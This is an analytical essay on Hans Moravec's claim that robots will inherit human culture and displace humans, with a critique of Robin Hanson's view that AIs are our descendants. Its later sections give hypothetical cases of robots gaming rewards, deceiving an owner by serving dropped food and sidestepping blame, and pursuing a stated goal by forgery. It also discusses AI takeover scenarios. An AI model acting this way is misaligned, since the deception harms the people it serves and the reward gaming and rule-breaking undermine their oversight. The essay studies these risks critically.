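# Robots as "mind children": Hans Moravec's claim that machines will inherit human culture

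## Hans Moravec, his texts and the question they raise

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" because he saw them as the offspring of human minds rather than human bodies. In two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), and in essays written between them, he predicted that robots would reach human intelligence around 2040 and then surpass it, and that biological humans would lose their place as the dominant intelligence on Earth. Humans could lose that place by going extinct or by living on in comfortable retirement, and Moravec was calm about either prospect. He thought the machines would be our cultural descendants, inheriting human knowledge, skills and habits as children inherit genes. For the people still alive at the time, he proposed practical measures such as a universal pension funded by taxes on robot companies.

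### A robot that needed five hours

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, and in high school he won science fair prizes for a light-following turtle and a tape-controlled hand. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that as a child he was very disappointed to realise he was not a robot.

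From 1971 to 1980 he worked at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where his doctoral project was the Stanford Cart. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) described it as a mobile robot the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a computer. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how to drive a lunar rover from Earth. Moravec complained that by his time it was the "poor relation" of another project in the laboratory. According to the laboratory page *Stanford Cart in 1979*, the Cart slid its camera from side to side to get several views of the scene. Moravec's program then found a few dozen corners of objects, compared the views to locate each corner in space, and planned a path around the objects. The Cart took about five hours to complete an obstacle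 course.

He moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1980 and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. The laboratory worked mostly on navigation, especially on maps that divide space into small cells, each with a continually updated estimate of whether it contains something. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to sell vehicles that find their way by sight.

Moravec's argument about the end of human dominance came from the slowness of the Cart. In the preface to *Robot*, which he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that each camera image was a mosaic of a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to touch every point once, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of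 artificial intelligence, held that existing computers were fast enough and lacked only the right programs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec decided that the field needed about a million times more computing power.

Nobody can say when thinking machines will arrive if the obstacle is a missing insight. But if the obstacle is computing power, and its price falls at a steady rate, one can project the date from that trend. The same trend implies that machines will pass the human level soon afterwards. Moravec saw this early. In September 1977, with the Cart still unfinished, he titled an informal report "Intelligent Machines: How to get there from here and What to do afterwards".

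### The texts and their dates

Moravec later recalled that he first wrote up his estimate of the necessary computing power in 1974. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the essay he later expanded into *Mind Children*, called for a crash programme in hardware. He dated the essay July 1976 and revised it in 1978. By Moravec's account, the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought it that year, and his curriculum vitae places it in the February 1979 issue.

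Moravec first presented the argument about inheritance academically in *Human Culture* (1987), a paper from the artificial-life workshop at Los Alamos in September 1987. Its subtitle, "A Genetic Takeover Underway", refers to the replacement of one carrier of heredity by another, in this case of DNA by culture held in machines. Readers often see the paper under a later date, as *Human Culture* (1989), because the publisher's volume containing it came out two years after the workshop. Between the workshop and the volume, in October 1988, Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* (1988), which was later translated into six languages.

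In the essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) then set out an early version of his robot timetable. He published pieces under that title at least eight times during the decade, in outlets as different as *Analog*, the *Siemens Review* and a NASA conference volume. *The Age of Robots* (1993) is longer and gives the fullest account of the machines. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, written in May 1994, reuses much of the same text. Oxford University Press published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in November 1998, though library catalogues date it to 1999 (Moravec, 1999).

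Moravec nearly published another book, *The Age of Mind*, which Blair had read as a work in progress and Bantam was to publish early in 1994. It covered four generations of robots, the retirement of humanity, and the "Exes", Moravec's word for former humans and former companies that have left Earth and its laws behind. In September 1996, Crosby (1996) asked the Extropians mailing list, in *Moravec's "Mind Age"*, where he could buy a Moravec book that he had seen reviewed but could not find. The next spring, *Analog*'s book columnist, Easton (1997), explained in *Moravec's Mind Age* that Moravec had sent him the manuscript of *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots* a couple of years before, and that he had shelved his review when Bantam cancelled the project.

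Two years later, Easton (1999) reviewed *Robot* in *The Reference Library*, reusing long stretches of his shelved review with the title changed. Both versions quote the same sentence, in which Moravec complains of the "angry few" who had responded to *Mind Children* with words like "immoral". So *Robot* is almost certainly a revised form of the cancelled Bantam book. The only inferred link is that *The Age of Mind* and *Mind Age* were the same manuscript, but they had the same publisher and subject, and "The Age of Mind" is the title of the sixth chapter of *Robot*. Much of what looks like Moravec's position of 1998 was therefore written by 1993 or 1994, and the essays and the second book are better read as versions of one text than as stages in a change of mind.

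The mailing list on which people were hunting for the manuscript belonged to the Extropians, a Californian group within transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Moravec was a prominent guest of the group. He wrote for its magazine *Extropy* in 1992 and 1993, and on 30 April 1994 he gave the keynote speech, "The Age of Robots", at its first conference, at the invitation of its leader, Max More. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later invited him to contribute to the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, where he published *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec also spoke to audiences outside the movement. His list of talks for 1989 includes a Unitarian church and a department store in Pittsburgh, and he later spoke at Davos and at NASA headquarters.

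### The forecast

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power starts from the retina, because it was the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. Nerve cells in the retina detect edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. By comparing the two, he estimated that the retina performs a billion computations per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In *Mind Children* he scaled this up by the number of neurons, which makes the brain equivalent to ten thousand retinas and gives ten trillion computations per second. In *Robot* he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. In its third chapter, *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) took the brain to be 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 trillion computations per second.

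One can object that nobody knew whether the rest of the brain computes as the retina does, and that merely choosing to scale by neuron count or by volume changes the estimate tenfold. This uncertainty hardly affects the predicted date. Moravec reckoned that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and at that rate a tenfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. His argument is weaker on software, because hardware equal to a brain still needs programs to make it think. Moravec bet that robotics researchers would add abilities to machines a few at a time, in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them.

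Moravec revised his forecasts for human-level machines several times. In the 1970s he thought a crash programme might produce them in ten years. In 1988 he expected ten-thousand-dollar computers to reach humanlike performance in forty years, and in 1998 he expected the same of thousand-dollar computers, again in forty years. The summary in *Robot* (1999) gives 2040 for human-level machines and 2050 for machines that surpass humans. He admitted that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

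The vehicle for all this is the universal robot, a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that runs programs for physical jobs as a personal computer runs programs for office work. Moravec gave it four generations of a decade each:

- The first (2000–2010), with the brainpower of a reptile, would see, move and handle objects well enough to run ready-made programs for tasks such as housecleaning.
- The second (2010–2020), on the scale of a small mammal, would learn on the job through conditioning modules, simple programs that reward or punish the robot's recent actions and so shape its character.
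- The third (2020–2030), on the scale of a monkey, would carry a simulation of its surroundings and rehearse its actions there before trying them.
- The fourth (2030–2040), on the human scale, would reason about that simulation and accept instructions as general as "earn a living".

Moravec's numbers for the scheme are inconsistent. In 1993 he gave the fourth generation 3 million MIPS, less than a third of his own figure for a brain at the time, and a year later he gave it 30 million. In 1994 he rated 1,000 MIPS as reptile-scale, but by 2004 he was comparing about the same power to a guppy's brain. He had also hoped that universal robots would reach the mass market by 2010, and they did not. These problems do little to weaken the claim about inheritance. Machines that arrived decades late could still inherit human culture, and what they inherited would depend on how people had built and trained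 them. The conditioning modules therefore matter more to the rest of his argument than the dates do.

### What was new in it

The idea that machines might succeed us was already well over a century old. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors", and who expected the machines to treat us kindly for as long as they needed us to feed and repair them. By *Erewhon* (1872) he was less sure, and feared that they would live on us as parasites. The physicist J. D. Bernal considered what long dependence on machines would do to the human race, and in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he imagined people exchanging their bodies for mechanical ones. Arthur C. Clarke, whose *Childhood's End* Moravec read again and again as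 a boy, wrote in *Machina Ex Deux* (Playboy, 1961) that "the tool we have invented is our successor". The family metaphor was not new either. In a 1932 story by John W. Campbell, the last two humans comfort themselves that "the children of men still live", meaning the machines. Moravec's additions were more practical. He supplied an estimate of computing power, a timetable and a sequence of machines that an engineer could try to build. He described the inheritance as a takeover, already under way, by a second line of heredity, culture. He also worked out in some detail how the people left on Earth would live and who would pay for it.

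### Safety claim, consolation or endorsement

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the machines could displace us from existence "rather quickly". He was less alarmed than others because he considered them our progeny. He thought we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". But he also thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, with "tame" superintelligences that would protect and support us "for a while".

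The promise of tame superintelligences is a safety claim. Someone who makes a safety claim names a mechanism and says that it makes a good outcome likely for humans or their values, so evidence against the mechanism is also evidence against the claim. For example, a father makes a safety claim when he tells his children that the smoke alarm will wake them, and finding that the alarm's battery is flat would refute it.

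Telling people not to be alarmed because the machines are our progeny looks more like a consolation, which gives people who cannot prevent an outcome a reason to mind it less. At a funeral, a friend may say that the dead woman had a long life and saw her grandchildren. This can be true and can help, but it has no bearing on whether she could have been saved.

The advice to bow out goes further. It is an endorsement, a judgement that an outcome is good and worth bringing about. A shopkeeper who wants her son to run the business, and hands him the keys years before she has to, endorses the succession rather than just tolerating it.

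Moravec rarely said which of these he meant, and some of his best-known lines can be read in any of the three ways. In 1991 he described intelligent machines as "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". If that is a prediction, readers will want to know what would make it come true. It could also be an invitation to look kindly on machines that are coming anyway, in which case a loose resemblance to us might be enough.

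Three questions help in assessing each of his proposals: what passes to the machines, what keeps it intact, and what do living people get? Machines could inherit skills and knowledge without goals or values, and learning everything humans know about chemistry would not teach a machine kindness. Whatever they inherit then has to survive many rounds of redesign by the machines themselves, so a safety claim must identify what would preserve it, such as a law, a customer or a conditioning module. Living people might get a pension and protection, or only the thought that something of theirs will go on, which could console them but would not make them safer. Endorsing a proposal does not require a good answer to the last question, because a person may judge a future worth bringing about even if nobody now alive gains from it.

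## The argument that machines inherit human culture

Moravec believed that human culture was already moving out of human bodies. He argued this at Los Alamos in 1987 and again a year later in the opening pages of *Mind Children*, where the argument has four steps:

1. People depend on a great deal of information from outside their genes, which they keep in their nervous systems, in libraries and in computers.
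2. With each passing year, machines do more of the work of maintaining that information and adding to it.
3. Sooner or later machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
4. Culture will then be able to evolve without human biology, because each generation of machines will pass it directly to the next.

At that point, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

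In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book, Moravec (1989) gave the history behind this argument. He estimated that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, which evolution took some three billion years to find. Learning was faster because an animal could try something new without growing a new body for each experiment. Some animals then became able to show others what they had learned, and eventually to tell them. Foresight let them judge an action before taking it. Moravec thought modern engineers were rediscovering in years techniques that had taken biological evolution millions of years. In this history, each new way of gaining information grows out of an older one and then outpaces it, and thinking machines come next.

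Hardly anyone would dispute that people depend on culture, or that machines carry more and more of it. Moravec's claim that machines will one day look after themselves is a forecast and may be wrong. If it comes true, his last step follows almost by definition, since machines that can do everything culture requires leave nothing for people to do. But the machines might not carry the parts of culture that people care about. Culture includes multiplication tables, recipes for nerve gas and the custom of visiting the sick, and Moravec's four steps would still hold if machines kept the first two and dropped the third. To show that machines would keep what people value, he needs a further premise about which parts of culture they would inherit.

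### The clay analogy

Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had used it for a theory about the origin of life. DNA and RNA are intricate molecules, and chemists have trouble explaining how either could have formed on a lifeless planet. Cairns-Smith suggested that life had started with a cruder hereditary material, clay, which later produced the intricate kind.

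The idea goes back to 1966, when Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that certain flaws in a crystal copy themselves as the crystal forms (Kloprogge and Hartman, *Clays and the Origin of Life*, 2022). A clay crystal grows by adding layers, and the pattern of defects on its growing face carries over into each new layer. If the crystal breaks, the pieces can go on growing with the same pattern. An online summary of the theory, *Genetic Takeover* (2000), explains how natural selection could then begin. Different patterns would speed up different chemical reactions on the crystal's surface, and a pattern that produced a protective organic coating would have an advantage. Over time the clays would make more and more complex organic molecules, until some of those molecules could copy themselves. For a while organisms would have both mineral and organic genes, but eventually control would pass entirely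 to the organic ones.

In Moravec's version, DNA plays the role of the clay. It built brains, brains produced culture, and culture now includes machines that may one day copy it without brains. Moravec was not quite the first to see the parallel. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, published in 1986, a year before the Los Alamos workshop, the biologist Richard Dawkins speculated that culture might leave DNA far behind, with computers leading the way. Tim Tyler, who has written several online essays on the subject, believes Moravec was first, but his own reference page, *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, quotes the Dawkins passage.

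The clay theory may well be wrong. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whom Tyler quotes, rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay, and because clays might never have become complex enough to make RNA. Kloprogge and Hartman are much more favourable, though the experiments they review mostly concern clays as catalysts rather than as genes. Moravec's argument depends only on the general point that heredity can move to a new material without breaking the line of descent, which could be true even if the clay theory is wrong. The physicist Paul Davies saw very little experimental evidence for the clay theory but still thought that principle sound.

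The analogy gives Moravec less support on the question of what survives the takeover. In the essay *Genetic Takeover*, Tyler points out that the new hereditary material need not be able to read the old one, and so has to "start from scratch". Some information may still get through indirectly, because the old genes build the surroundings in which the new ones evolve. The organism's parts also change roughly one at a time, so each new part tends to do the job of the part it replaces. Tyler concludes that something of the ancestors can survive in this way. According to Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle*, however, it is difficult to imagine how life could have gone from storing information in crystal defects to storing it in sequences of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Tyler also compares the old material to a booster rocket,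 which a spaceship drops as dead weight once it leaves the atmosphere, though people who identify with the old material will find this less cheering than he does.

The later move from RNA to DNA, which most biologists accept in some form, is a kinder precedent. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, simulated it with model cells that used RNA for both their genes and their enzymes. They gave the cells a gene for a new enzyme that turns RNA's building blocks into DNA's. When this enzyme worked as fast as the others, DNA used up the material the cells needed for their RNA enzymes, and the population collapsed. At a twenty-fifth of that speed, RNA and DNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time, but the cells were liable to revert to RNA alone. DNA became securely established only after the researchers made RNA a worse template for copying.

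When DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, the information itself was preserved. RNA and DNA pair their units in the same way, so a cell can copy a sequence directly from one to the other. RNA also survived, because cells kept using it for chemical work. A genetic takeover can therefore preserve the information and keep the old carrier in use, or it can do neither.

Human culture probably contains some material that machines can copy and some that depends on human bodies. Texts, diagrams and recordings can be copied into machines almost letter for letter, as RNA sequences were copied into DNA. But people never had to write down what their bodies already supplied, such as the distress that most adults feel at the sound of a crying baby. A machine can store any number of descriptions of that distress without feeling it. Genes do much to produce the distress, and Moravec expects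 machines to displace genes. Machines would then need a substitute that does the same job, just as nucleic acids, if they took over from clay, would have had to replace whatever the clay did. Moravec's statement that DNA will be out of a job makes this easy to miss, because it suggests the loss of a molecule, which few people would mind.

### Usurpers and descendants

Moravec was blunter in the prologue to *Mind Children*. He wrote that what awaits us is "not oblivion", yet in the next sentence a tide of cultural change has carried humanity off, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". "Usurped" implies that the machines have no right to take our place, although progeny are usually the rightful heirs. A prince who deposes his father is still his son, but the father can hardly count on good treatment because of it. The image of the tide complicates the usurpation, since nobody decides on a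 tide or is to blame for one, and so nobody is responsible for what happens to humanity.

Moravec compares today's machines to newborns in need of parental care. He expects them to become as complex as people within a century, and eventually to develop into something beyond everything we know. He thinks we can take pride in them when they call themselves our descendants.

Machines calling themselves our descendants would be weak evidence of descent. New dynasties have often claimed kinship with the old ones to make their rule look legitimate, and they could do so easily. A machine that had learned from human writing could produce the word "descendant" whether or not it had kept anything that people valued. It is also unclear who would feel the pride. If the human race has gone by then, only people who lived earlier can feel it, including the reader of 1988 who imagines the scene. It could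 be a real consolation for that reader, but it would not protect anyone who is alive when the machines start to usurp humans.

Elsewhere in the book, Moravec drops the image of a tide. He borrows Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker and argues that people have acquired partial sight and can guide the watchmaker's hand. He says he has argued for "the goal of nudging that hand in the direction of further improved vision". This endorsement is hard to reconcile with the prologue. If people can guide the hand, the outcome is partly up to them, and saying that it was going to happen anyway no longer fully answers someone who objects.

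### Following a promise into the machine

Whether there is much to be proud of depends on what the machines inherit, which the argument leaves unstated. Promising is a useful example. Suppose a man promises on Monday to help his neighbour move house on Saturday. On Friday a friend invites him to spend the next day sailing. He declines and helps his neighbour move, a little grumpily.

Knowing what a promise is differs from being committed to keeping one, though the two are easy to confuse because most adults have both the knowledge and the commitment. A confidence trickster knows what a promise is, probably better than an honest person does, because his living depends on predicting how people will behave once they have his word. So even between two human brains, the information can pass without the commitment. Parents who want to hand on both do much more than state the rule. They scold a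 child who breaks her word, trust her when she has kept it, and let her find out how it feels when a friend does not turn up.

Books preserve only information, and they do so well but imperfectly. In one online collection, Moravec's list of the places where people store information outside their genes ends with "most importantly, computers", while in Tyler's copies it ends with "most recently, computers". Still, wording can last for thousands of years. Scholars can read the oaths in ancient Hittite treaties, including which gods were to punish anyone who broke them, but no scholar feels bound by them. A written norm regains its force only when a reader already cares about something it appeals to, such as fairness or the good opinion of the neighbours.

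A machine that merely stores a text about promises is in the same position as a book containing it. A machine that can also answer questions about promises, and predict what people will do when someone breaks one, has richer information, perhaps richer than any person's, but it is still no more committed to keeping promises than a trickster who understands them and exploits them. The commitment survives only if the norm affects what the machine does when it would benefit from breaking its word.

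Moravec's robot designs separate a robot's knowledge from its conditioning. Knowledge about promises would go in the simulation where the robot rehearses its actions, which in the advanced models of *After Life* also predicts how people will react. The conditioning modules respond only to messages of success or trouble. If nothing in the robot sends a trouble message when it lets someone down, it could predict a neighbour's disappointment exactly and still break its promise. An engineer could add such a message, and Moravec had ideas about how, but filling the machine with human culture would not add it automatically.

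The last step is from one machine to its successor. Moravec thought that any mind that wanted to live forever "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", so it could revise its promise-keeping along with everything else. A machine might keep the habit because it was useful, but people rely on promises partly because they cannot look inside one another's heads, and machines that could inspect each other's programs might need them less. Moravec remarked in *After Life* that genes and ideas often disappear when the conditions that gave rise to them change, and he saw this as a reason to store them in databanks spread through the universe. A databank would preserve the norm only as a record, as clay tablets preserved the Hittite oaths.

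### What spreads and what people value

Cultures have long handed down commitments as well as information, but the reason this has worked may no longer hold after the takeover.

A practice survives in a culture if people keep taking it up. That can happen because it is good for them, because it is catchy or frightening, or because groups that have it conquer groups that do not. Moravec knew that the resulting culture need not suit human beings. The first chapter of *Robot*, which he put online as *Escape Velocity* (1998), sets a picture of a Latooka village beside one of Manhattan. He explains that people evolved over more than a million years for something like the village, and that culture produced Manhattan much too fast for their biology to keep up. He was not surprised that many people find the adjustment uncomfortable, or that some never manage it.

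In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler retells the same history in terms of memes, Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread by copying. Farming multiplied the number of people and so the number of brains that could hold memes. Writing made copying more accurate, and printing made it faster. Tyler argues that at each stage the successful memes were those that rewarded the people who helped copy them. Many memes still spread only if a person agrees to copy them. He regards this as a bottleneck that superintelligent machines will remove, and computer viruses already get around it.

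Moravec looks forward to machines taking over human culture, and writes of the memes that "the future belongs to them". But as long as every song, law and recipe has to pass through human heads, none can last for many generations unless enough people like it, believe it, fear it or profit from it. Plenty of rubbish and some horrors still survive, but this dependence on people stops culture from drifting entirely away from what they want, and a practice that killed everyone who adopted it would soon die out. Culture has long served people tolerably well because it depends on them, and that dependence would end once machines could copy and extend culture by themselves, as Moravec concludes they will.

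Moravec would probably reply that machines have foresight. In *After Life* he expected culture to "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots", with each generation designing a smarter one instead of waiting for blind variation to produce it. He is partly right, because a designer can deliberately keep a trait that would lose out in open competition, as people keep old breeds of sheep that are no longer profitable. But foresight will help machines preserve human values only if they want those values to continue. Otherwise it will help them remove those values sooner. Competition would also continue. Moravec acknowledged in the same article that a household robot slow to adapt could lose "the battle for economic survival" to a rival's product, and he later expected much fiercer selection among the Exes in space.

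Some human norms would probably survive a machine takeover. Machines that trade with one another may need reliable agreements as much as merchants do, so something like promise-keeping could spread among them for the same reasons it spread among us. Norms that protect those who have nothing to trade, such as looking after the old or honouring obligations to the dead, are less likely to survive. Biological humans would then be among those with nothing to trade, so a machine civilisation might keep its contracts scrupulously and still feel no obligation to support them.

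### Hanson's literal descendants

The best later version of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Moravec left open whether "mind children" was a metaphor, but Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023).

He begins by arguing that evolution has made us wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, and has made us favour our descendants even when they differ greatly from us. He thinks people who fear AI are treating a descendant as a rival, which he calls "a huge evolutionary mistake". To show that AIs are descendants, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years those parts were mostly in DNA, but he claims that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes"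 in this sense have been in culture. We are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value many things from that culture, including laughter, friendship, law and democracy. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these features on.

Hanson defended the definition in a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026). In general Darwinian theory, he writes, selection favours things that tend to cause similar things in the future, which tend to do the same. Those future things are descendants, and DNA is one special case. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles along in the same direction, their movements are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share very few features with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might start a longer line of descendants. If you write a novel and other authors imitate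 it, those authors and their novels count as your descendants too.

A definition this broad is legitimate, and it shows that descent does not require DNA. But it also includes a kicked pebble, so being someone's descendant is no great distinction. The breadth also damages the argument from instinct. Hanson's evidence that evolved creatures indulge their descendants has to come mostly from how creatures treat their young, as when a bear defends her cubs. He uses "descendant" in the narrow sense when he claims that we have evolved to favour our descendants, but in the broad sense when he claims that AIs are descendants. An instinct that evolved for babies may not respond to software.

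Hanson accepts that some descendants matter more than others. He thinks we should indulge descendants more if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants, and are more likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these criteria, mainly because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. That addresses the first criterion, though they may inherit only information and not commitments. It doesn't address harm to our other descendants, which is what his opponents worry about. An AI that displaced our grandchildren would do badly on that criterion even if it had inherited much of our culture. Hanson had answered in 2023 that AIs were far from being either able or inclined to kill us, but that is a factual claim about the machines, and it would matter just as much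 if they were not our descendants.

Readers of the later post raised a more basic objection. One replied that people rarely give moral weight to descendants simply as descendants, and instead care about particular people they know, and about humanity because its members share traits such as a capacity for human-like experience. Another thought that few evolutionary biologists would accept Hanson's use of the word "descendant", though his argument does not depend on the word. The same reader also made an objection that is harder to answer, which is that even if the word covers both children and AIs, Hanson has given no reason why people's concern for children should extend to AIs.

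Adoption shows fairly well what people care about. Parents love adopted children who have none of their DNA, so Hanson is right that DNA is not essential. But they love the particular child, not a carrier of their influence, and would go on loving her if she grew up to reject everything they had taught her. Similarly, a novelist may be flattered by her imitators and still leave her house to her daughter.

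Hanson moves quickly between descriptive and normative claims. He claims that culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does, that AIs are taking on features of that culture and will pass them to their successors, and that evolved creatures indulge their descendants. These claims are descriptive, and evidence could support or refute them. His claims that AIs are "worthy" descendants, and that we ought to indulge them and leave them free to choose what they become, are normative. He gets from the descriptive claims to the normative ones by remarking that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones. But natural selection does not approve or disapprove of anything. A couple who decide to have no children may be making an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but it would be strange to reproach them for it.

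On a more modest reading, the essay tries to talk people out of an instinctive objection to AI. If people object to AI only because it is alien, Hanson can fairly reply that their instincts about aliens are a poor guide to things that humans have made and taught. He has much less to offer people who object because they expect to lose their livelihoods or their lives.

His own analogy illustrates the difficulty. He imagines people on Earth who want to ban space travel because settlers in space might one day dominate them, and argues that they would be wrong, since the settlers do not exist yet and would be descendants of people on Earth. He concedes in brackets that some hostility might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's, an exception that in the case of AI applies to nearly everyone who has children.

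## How robots would acquire human values

Moravec's argument about inheritance leaves open whether machines would care about any of the culture they inherited. In *Robot* he seems confident that they would. The publisher's synopsis, reprinted by the bookseller Blackwell's, quotes him as writing that intelligent machines will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he had made the weaker claim that our values were shaping the machines, which could be true even if the machines didn't share those values.

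The stronger claim depends on how the robots would be designed, which Moravec described in much the same way in essay after essay. The designs relied on conditioning, a model of the world that includes people, imitation, and reasoning towards goals that people state. The robots would acquire these abilities roughly in that order as their computers improved.

### Conditioning in the kitchen

Moravec's running example is a robot chopping beef for a Stroganoff. A first-generation robot follows a fixed list of steps. If it bangs its elbow on a cabinet, it will keep doing so until the owner finds it somewhere else to work or asks the software company for a fix. A second-generation robot has alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each alternative has a weight, a number for how desirable it is compared with the others. "Pain" programs detect trouble, such as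 collisions, and lower the weights of whatever the robot has just done. "Pleasure" programs raise the weights when the batteries are well charged or the robot has finished a job efficiently.

The robot can adapt to the kitchen this way without anyone telling it about the cabinet. Suppose, for illustration, that both hands start with a weight of 10, the robot chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and each bang of the right elbow lowers the right hand's weight by 2. At first the robot is equally likely to use either hand. After three bangs, the right hand's weight is 4 and the left hand's is still 10, so the robot uses its right hand only two times in seven.

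By 1994 Moravec was calling the pain and pleasure programs "conditioning modules", and he wrote that they define the robot's likes and dislikes. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, he explained that "I don't like to bump into things" would be a compact way for a robot to report that it gets a negative signal whenever it has a collision or imagines one (Platt, in *Superhumanism*). The likes and dislikes he listed are not particularly human, and are much like what people want from a household appliance. The sample set in *Robots Among Us* (Moravec, 1999) rewards the robot for working fast and keeping its batteries charged, and punishes it for breaking or hitting things.

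The reward for speed alone can teach the robot to do something its owner doesn't want. For example, she might like her beef in thin strips, which take the robot six minutes to cut, while thick chunks take three. No module responds to thickness, so the robot earns the speed reward when it happens to cut chunks and nothing when it cuts strips. After a few weeks it cuts chunks every time, which is a steady improvement by the only measure it has.

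Moravec's remedy was to have some modules respond to the words "good!" and "bad!", so that an owner could train her robot much as people train circus animals. Suppose she tastes beef that the robot chopped an hour ago and says "bad!". The modules adjust the robot's recent actions, so they would change how it carries in the plates, which it has just done, rather than how it chops beef. She can probably fix the problem by standing at the chopping board and scolding the robot at the right moment.

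However, rewarding a robot for hearing "good!" trains it to get her to say the word, which is only a sign that she is pleased. The sign is usually reliable, but it can mislead when she doesn't know what happened. For instance, if the robot drops the meat on the floor, puts it back in the pan and serves it, she still enjoys her dinner and says "good!", which makes the robot a little more likely to do the same again.

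Moravec expected some sets of modules to go wrong. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that the modules would interact with each other, the robot's programs and its surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Testing rough candidate sets in real robots would be slow and might endanger the testers, so he wanted factory supercomputers to screen them first in simulation. The simulator would contain thousands of models of everyday interactions, such as whether a given grip can lift a given object, learned from the experience of working robots. This screening would probably catch a robot that swung its knife about. It would catch the dropped meat only if engineers had included people's objection to eating off the floor in the simulation, and engineers who had thought of that objection could have built it into the modules from the start.

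### Learning what people feel

Moravec's third generation of robots rehearses its work in simulation. If a robot's elbow hits a cabinet while it practices cooking, its weights change as if the collision had happened, and it cooks properly at the first real attempt. By the end of the 1990s, Moravec had extended the simulation to people. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes a robot that models the name, value, proper place and purpose of the things around it, as well as the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of humans and other robots. He thought developing the simulators would require thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience.

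In Moravec's example, someone asks a robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and honestly answers that its owner enjoys dinner by candlelight and that it enjoys pleasing her.

As with promises, the robot knows her tastes through the simulation and likes pleasing her because of the conditioning. Platt's interview has a similar example, in which a robot reasons that it must be careful with an object because its owner values the object and would be angry if it broke. Such a robot understands ownership and anger fairly well. But the only reason it gives for being careful is the owner's anger, and that reason would disappear if it could blame the damage on someone else.

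Imitation looks more promising. A robot whose simulation includes people could watch someone do a task and write itself a program to do the same. An owner may never tell the robot to cut food into thin strips, but it can learn to do so by watching her cook. People pass on many standards this way without stating them, and no engineer could list them all.

Moravec had something like this in mind when he told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from us, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". Methods are easier to imitate than goals because they are visible. A robot might see its owner put half the dinner in a separate dish and learn to do the same. It would need to use its model of her mind to work out that she is saving the food for a sick neighbour. The robot would also see her sulk, tell white lies and leave the washing-up for someone else. Moravec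 gave Platt no rule for deciding which of our goals a robot should imitate.

The remark also covers only robots that were "still in our thrall", before they could do every job better than people. Later in the article, Platt extends the claim to their remote descendants. Summarizing rather than quoting Moravec, he writes that even robots smarter than us should keep many of our priorities and values, because they will develop from our initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA.

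### Goals that people state

The fourth generation of robots would accept a goal in words and work out how to achieve it. Moravec's model for this was STRIPS, the reasoning program of Shakey, a mobile robot built in the late 1960s at SRI, a research institute in California. STRIPS described the robot's situation in formal logic and found a plan by proving that certain actions would produce the requested result. The computers of 1969 limited Shakey to manoeuvring around a few blocks. Moravec thought that far more powerful computers would let a robot turn an order as broad as "make a smarter robot" into a detailed program.

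Moravec wrote approvingly that a theorem prover with a correct description of the problem, and enough time and space, would find a solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required", if one existed. That is worrying in a robot whose owner has told it to earn a living, because it could do so by forgery. The owner doesn't mention forgery because she would never need to rule it out for a person, so something in the robot other than her instruction has to rule it out.

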